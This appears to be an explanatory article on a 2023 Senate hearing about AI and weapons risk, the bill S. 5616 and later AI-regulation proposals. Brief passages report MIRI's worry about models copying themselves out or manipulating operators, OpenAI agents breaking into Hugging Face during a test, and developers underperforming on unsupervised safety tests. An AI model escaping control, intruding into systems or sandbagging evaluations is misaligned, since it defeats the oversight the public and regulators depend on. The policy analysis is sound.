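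The evidence from 2025 is more worrying. In April, researchers at the nonprofit SecureBio and their colleagues published a test of practical problem-solving in virology. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone trying to make such a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July.

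But a high score on a written test doesn't mean a beginner can do the work. In a summer 2025 trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks similar to those used in work with viruses. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. AI developers have released much stronger models since then, so the trial is weaker evidence about the risk at the end of 2026.

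AI also complicates Murdick's preferred remedy. Allen warned at the hearing that safety rules based on lists of known pathogens would miss new ones designed with AI. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past the software that DNA sellers use to check orders. The software's makers improved it before the researchers published, but some designs still got through.

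Murdick looks right about the chatbots of 2023. His argument has weakened as models have learned to answer the practical questions that published papers leave open. But the 2025 trial also counts against Alstott's claim that information was the last barrier, since most beginners failed even with an AI adviser.

### "Fundamentally safe" AI

Romney said the testimony had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul". Allen encouraged him by saying that electricity was also a disaster at first, causing constant fires and killing people who worked with it, until companies and government agencies made it safe through deliberate effort. He thought AI could be made safe in the same way.

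Hassan wanted AI to be safe by design and did not want to rely on training it to make good decisions. In the hearing transcript from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, she describes "fundamentally safe" AI as AI that criminals can't easily abuse and that can't easily behave in unexpected, harmful ways. She said the law should eventually restrict all AI hardware to running fundamentally safe systems. The proposal is appealing after the Llama 2 episode because a limit built into a chip would be harder to remove than one trained into a model.

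Murdick agreed that the government should pay for research on safe AI. But he said that, to his knowledge, there was "no clear direction" for building hardware that could stop a troublesome system from running. Such hardware might be possible, but basic questions had to be answered first. One difficulty is that a chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether a model is helping to design a medicine or a poison.

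Work on hardware has since focused on simpler tasks. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in December 2025 that it had built software that could help verify which country a chip is in. The software could help catch smugglers, but it can't be used to check whether the AI running on the chip is safe.

When Hassan asked Alstott which research questions mattered most for safer AI, he chose interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Researchers try to find out how the model represents concepts and makes plans, so they can predict with some confidence what it will do in new situations. Alstott, who called himself a "lapsed neuroscientist", compared this to studying a brain without having to cut open a skull. He said the methods have to improve at least as fast as the AI does, or they will fail in the long run.

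Methods for understanding AI models have improved a good deal. In 2024 Anthropic researchers identified millions of concepts inside one of the company's models, and in 2025 they showed a model choosing a rhyme before it wrote the line ending in it. But they said that their method captured only a fraction of what the model was doing, even on short prompts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in late 2025 that it was giving less priority to understanding models completely and more to partial methods with practical uses. The field still seems to be behind by Alstott's standard.

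### Encryption

Hassan also asked about quantum computers, whose threat to encryption was the subject of her 2022 law. Murdick wrote that a machine able to break modern encryption might be decades away, but told her that switching to encryption that can resist such machines was an "extremely high priority" because the switch would take years. He was less worried about quantum sensors, which Hassan feared could expose stealth aircraft, since most were still "research toys". None of the witnesses suggested that AI might find flaws in encryption without a quantum computer. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, the two companies reported that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and said that the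 public faced no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). According to the companies, the flaws do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, so the switch Murdick recommended would help against these flaws too. Both companies have brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027.

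## Proposals for regulating AI, from the hearing to a Senate bill

After the three witnesses made their recommendations at the September 2023 hearing, Romney told them he had understood about half of what they said, perhaps less. He didn't think senators could work out the stages of AI development and write safeguards for each one. He said that if he ran a bank and was worried about several new threats, he would start by putting one person in charge of all of them and let that person hire the experts. He asked who should have that role in the government, and whether it should go to the Department of Homeland Security, which already had "so much on their plate", or to a new agency. Fifteen months later he introduced a bill that would have given the job to a new office in the Commerce Department.

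### Three answers to Romney

Alstott agreed with Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that some part of the government already had authority over most uses of AI. The Transportation Department could deal with self-driving cars, and the health department with medical AI. But no agency had clear authority to deal with someone building or releasing an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed. Alstott suggested giving that authority to an independent agency, Homeland Security, the Commerce Department or the Energy Department. He seemed to care less about which agency was chosen than about its powers. The agency had to understand the technology and be able to stop the release of a dangerous model.

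He was right about the gap. Six weeks after the hearing, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their largest models but gave no agency the power to block a release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Alstott also proposed six actions, four of them on AI: reports on large computing clusters, security against theft, independent assessments of frontier models, and a protected way for companies to share safety problems. The other two concerned companies that sell custom DNA or the machines that make it. He compared the assessments to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. When Lankford complained that everyone talked about "responsible AI" without defining it, Alstott said that there is no such thing in physics as a responsible rocket launch, and that regulators just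 approve launches that point away from people's houses. Lankford replied that Congress would still have to put something into a statute.

Murdick wanted to start by gathering information. He told Romney that companies should report AI incidents, some voluntarily and some under legal duties, and that each day of delay meant lost evidence. He also wanted more and better auditors, in GAO and outside government, and a catalog of the powers that bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission already had over AI. Murdick wrote that a new agency might be useful in the longer term, but that it would take time and money to set up and shouldn't hold up other work. He warned from experience that a new organization given a lot of money at the outset easily makes mistakes, and said Congress should release the money in stages.

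In his closing remarks, Allen apologized to Romney for not having answered him. He said that existing regulators were pretty good at handling application-specific AI, such as a system that learns from satellite images to recognize military vehicles. ChatGPT learned from almost the entire internet, and it will give advice on medicine, money or the design of a nuclear submarine. No existing regulator fits a system that general. Allen thought a new agency, or a new organization inside an existing one, was worth considering. His written testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee went further. It called for licensing the most advanced models and for know-your-customer rules, which would require cloud companies to establish who their buyers are and watch for dangerous transactions.

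Murdick and Alstott mostly disagreed about what to do first. Incident reports are a good way to learn about frequent harms, but a government can't rely on trial and error when the harm is a pandemic that kills millions. But an agency with the power to block models needs reliable tests, and Alstott himself testified that the science of assessing AI for dangerous capabilities was still in its infancy. Congress could have adopted both approaches, but Romney's proposals followed Alstott's.

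### The framework of April 2024

On April 16, 2024, Romney and Senators Jack Reed (D-RI), Jerry Moran (R-KS), and Angus King (I-ME) sent a proposal to the leaders of the Senate's working group on AI. Hassan did not sign. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), cites the subcommittee's hearing for the claims that advanced models could help create extreme national security risks and that the government might lack the authority to respond. The footnote credits only Alstott. The senators also conceded, as Murdick had argued, that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online.

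The framework covered future models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Alstott had suggested that figure in his written testimony, and the executive order had since adopted it. A developer would have had to notify the government before training such a model and get a license before releasing it. Tiered licenses would have let developers release low-risk models for anyone to download but restricted riskier ones to vetted customers.

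The senators left Romney's question open and proposed four options for the overseer. Three were on Alstott's list: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. The fourth option, which replaced Homeland Security, was a coordinating body like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several agencies jointly review foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.

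The working group's report largely sidestepped the threat to human life, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). That June, Romney complained that the United States had still taken "no regulatory action" against AI's most serious dangers.

### How the bill would have worked

On December 19, 2024, Hassan joined the four senators in introducing S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill's fifth finding names the subcommittee and the hearing, and repeats the April letter's sentence about them almost word for word.

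The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. It covered general-purpose models and models designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cyber operations. A covered model also had to be "accessible to users in the United States". This condition is odd because the bill dealt with models that had not yet been released. The sponsors presumably meant models intended for American users.

A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official, would have been in charge. Eight agencies would each have lent it at least one employee. It could have hired up to 50 more people outside the normal civil service rules on hiring and pay. That flexibility would have helped with a problem Allen described at the hearing, where he said the Pentagon's AI center had permission for 100 staff but the military sent it people who might know nothing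 about AI.

The review would have gone like this:

1. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the office designs a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.
2. A developer that wants to release a covered model runs the test, notifies the office and sends in the results.
3. The office may open a review. It then has 90 days from accepting the notice to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can ask the developer for more material.
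4. If the office finds that the model still poses too much risk to national security, it may prohibit release. It must tell the developer within five days of finishing the review and explain why.
5. The developer can ask for another review, which the office must finish within 90 days. It can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

A developer that used every stage could have waited about nine months. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to 10 years in prison, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

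The test would have measured a model against a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create one of these threats without the model. RAND made the same kind of comparison in its biological weapons experiment.

### Data centers, customers and the "presumption of approval"

Section 8 lists the duties of everyone the bill covered. The bill would have required owners of the largest data centers to report each center's location and ownership. A data center counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach the bill's threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Chips never sustain full speed throughout a training run because they spend time waiting for data. At 40% of the maximum speed, the run would take about 29 days.

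An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format then common for training, so the threshold equals about 100,000 H100s. Alstott had wanted reports on clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. With 10,000 H100s, the same run would take about 290 days at 40% of full speed. A developer willing to wait that long could therefore have trained a covered model in a data center that nobody had to report, but would still have had to test the model before release.

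Section 8 would also have required cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips to follow know-your-customer standards for foreign customers. Developers would have had to protect their models from theft and follow government standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm.

The sponsors promise "a presumption of approval" in their summary, which appears in the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. No part of the bill, including section 8, contains such a clause. The closest equivalent is that a developer would have broken the bill's ban only by releasing a model that the office had already prohibited, and the office would not have had to review every model. By contrast, the April framework would have kept a model off the market until its developer had a license.

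This left a gap because Section 8 required a developer to test its model and submit the results, but not to wait for a decision before releasing it. Read literally, the bill would have let a company publish a model for download the day after submitting its results, and a prohibition three months later could not have recalled the copies. The office could perhaps have closed the gap through regulations, which the bill required it to write within a year.

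### What became of Alstott's six actions

The written version of Alstott's testimony gives figures for several of his proposals, so it is possible to compare them closely with the bill.

| Alstott's proposal | S. 5616 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips report to the government, have adequate cybersecurity and vet anyone running a very large computation | Reports only from data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second; chip sellers and cloud companies vet foreign customers only | Narrowed |
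| Security against theft and leaks for models above 10^26 operations, covering those who handle the code and those who handle the hardware | Binding cybersecurity standards for developers of such models, but not for separate hardware operators | Mostly kept |
| Independent assessments before training, at intervals during training and before release, with power to halt development or release | Developer runs the government's test before release, and the office can block release only; red-teaming standards apply during training, but government reviews do not | Narrowed |
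| Safe harbor for companies and agencies to share safety problems | None, though the government may advise developers on good practice | Dropped |
| Know-your-customer rules for sellers of custom DNA and DNA-making machines | None | Dropped |
| Screening of synthetic DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) | None | Dropped |

The bill's most surprising omission is the screening of DNA orders, which Alstott and Murdick both wanted. The framework had already left it out. Perhaps the senators wanted a bill about AI alone, since rules for DNA sellers would have involved another industry and probably another committee. But if Murdick was right that physical materials are the better place to stop an attack, the bill left out the more useful measure.

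### Support and objections

Groups that campaign on AI safety welcomed the bill. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, the group's president, Brad Carson, called it "a major step forward" and urged Congress not to put the problem off. The Center for AI Policy also praised it strongly in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024).

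The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, had sent Romney detailed comments on the framework in May 2024. MIRI's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) called the plan "an excellent first step" but objected that it dealt only with people misusing AI. MIRI also worried that a model might cause harm on its own, for example by copying itself out of a company's computers or manipulating the people who run it. That could happen during training or internal testing, so MIRI wanted tests during development as well as before release.

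The bill didn't adopt this advice. It barred the office from requiring tests for anything except the five listed threats, and its baseline measured how much a model helps a person, which is a poor way to find out what the model might do unasked. The sponsors had a reasonable case for a short list. Alstott had told the subcommittee that Americans disagree about many values but largely agree on national security and public safety, which made those a good place to start. The office would also have had to study unforeseen risks every two years. Still, MIRI's objection looks stronger after 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The bill required no government review of a model that its developer did not release.

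MIRI also said that a fixed computing threshold weakens over time. It estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the computation, about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and escape the rules. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have recommended changes at least every two years, but only Congress could have made them.

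MIRI argued that AI companies shouldn't be "grading their own homework" and asked for outside audits. The sponsors described their test as a "take-home test". The government would have graded it, which partly answers MIRI's objection, but the developer would have taken it unsupervised. A company that didn't try hard to draw out dangerous abilities would have had better results to submit.

Deborah Raji had objected that licensing would shield the leading companies from competitors. The bill addressed this objection better than the framework did because it required no license, and anyone who could afford a training run of that size could probably afford the test. A review of up to 90 days would still have been a serious delay in a fast-moving market.

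### The bill's end and the proposals of 2026

Romney and Hassan sat on HSGAC, but the Senate referred S. 5616 to the Commerce Committee, which was natural because the bill put the office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed 15 days after its introduction, when the Congress ended. Romney retired the same day, and no senator appears to have reintroduced the bill under its old title.

Its main ideas reappeared in later bills. In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program in the Energy Department and a ban on releasing frontier models whose developers didn't take part. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

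The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, is closer to Murdick's advice. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would apply to AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). These developers would have to publish safety reports before releasing new models, report accidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and submit to audits by licensed private organizations. The center was formerly called the AI Safety Institute, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

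NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that without federal staff to enforce it, the draft was "just words on paper". The biggest dispute was over a three-year ban on state rules for developing AI models, an issue that S. 5616 had not addressed.

By September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a tougher bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would let the government block unsafe models, as S. 5616 would have done, and would also give AI companies a legal duty of care. It too would override state AI laws. Two days after that report, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding government safety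 standards and mandatory independent evaluations, and urged Congress to leave strong state laws in place.

Some AI companies now also want a regulator. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers test their models for four catastrophic risks and answer to an agency with the authority to act on the results (Anthropic, 2026). One of the four is loss of control, which MIRI had asked Romney to add.

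In October, Maria Cantwell set out six principles for AI legislation, including a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). She is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, which received S. 5616, when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027.
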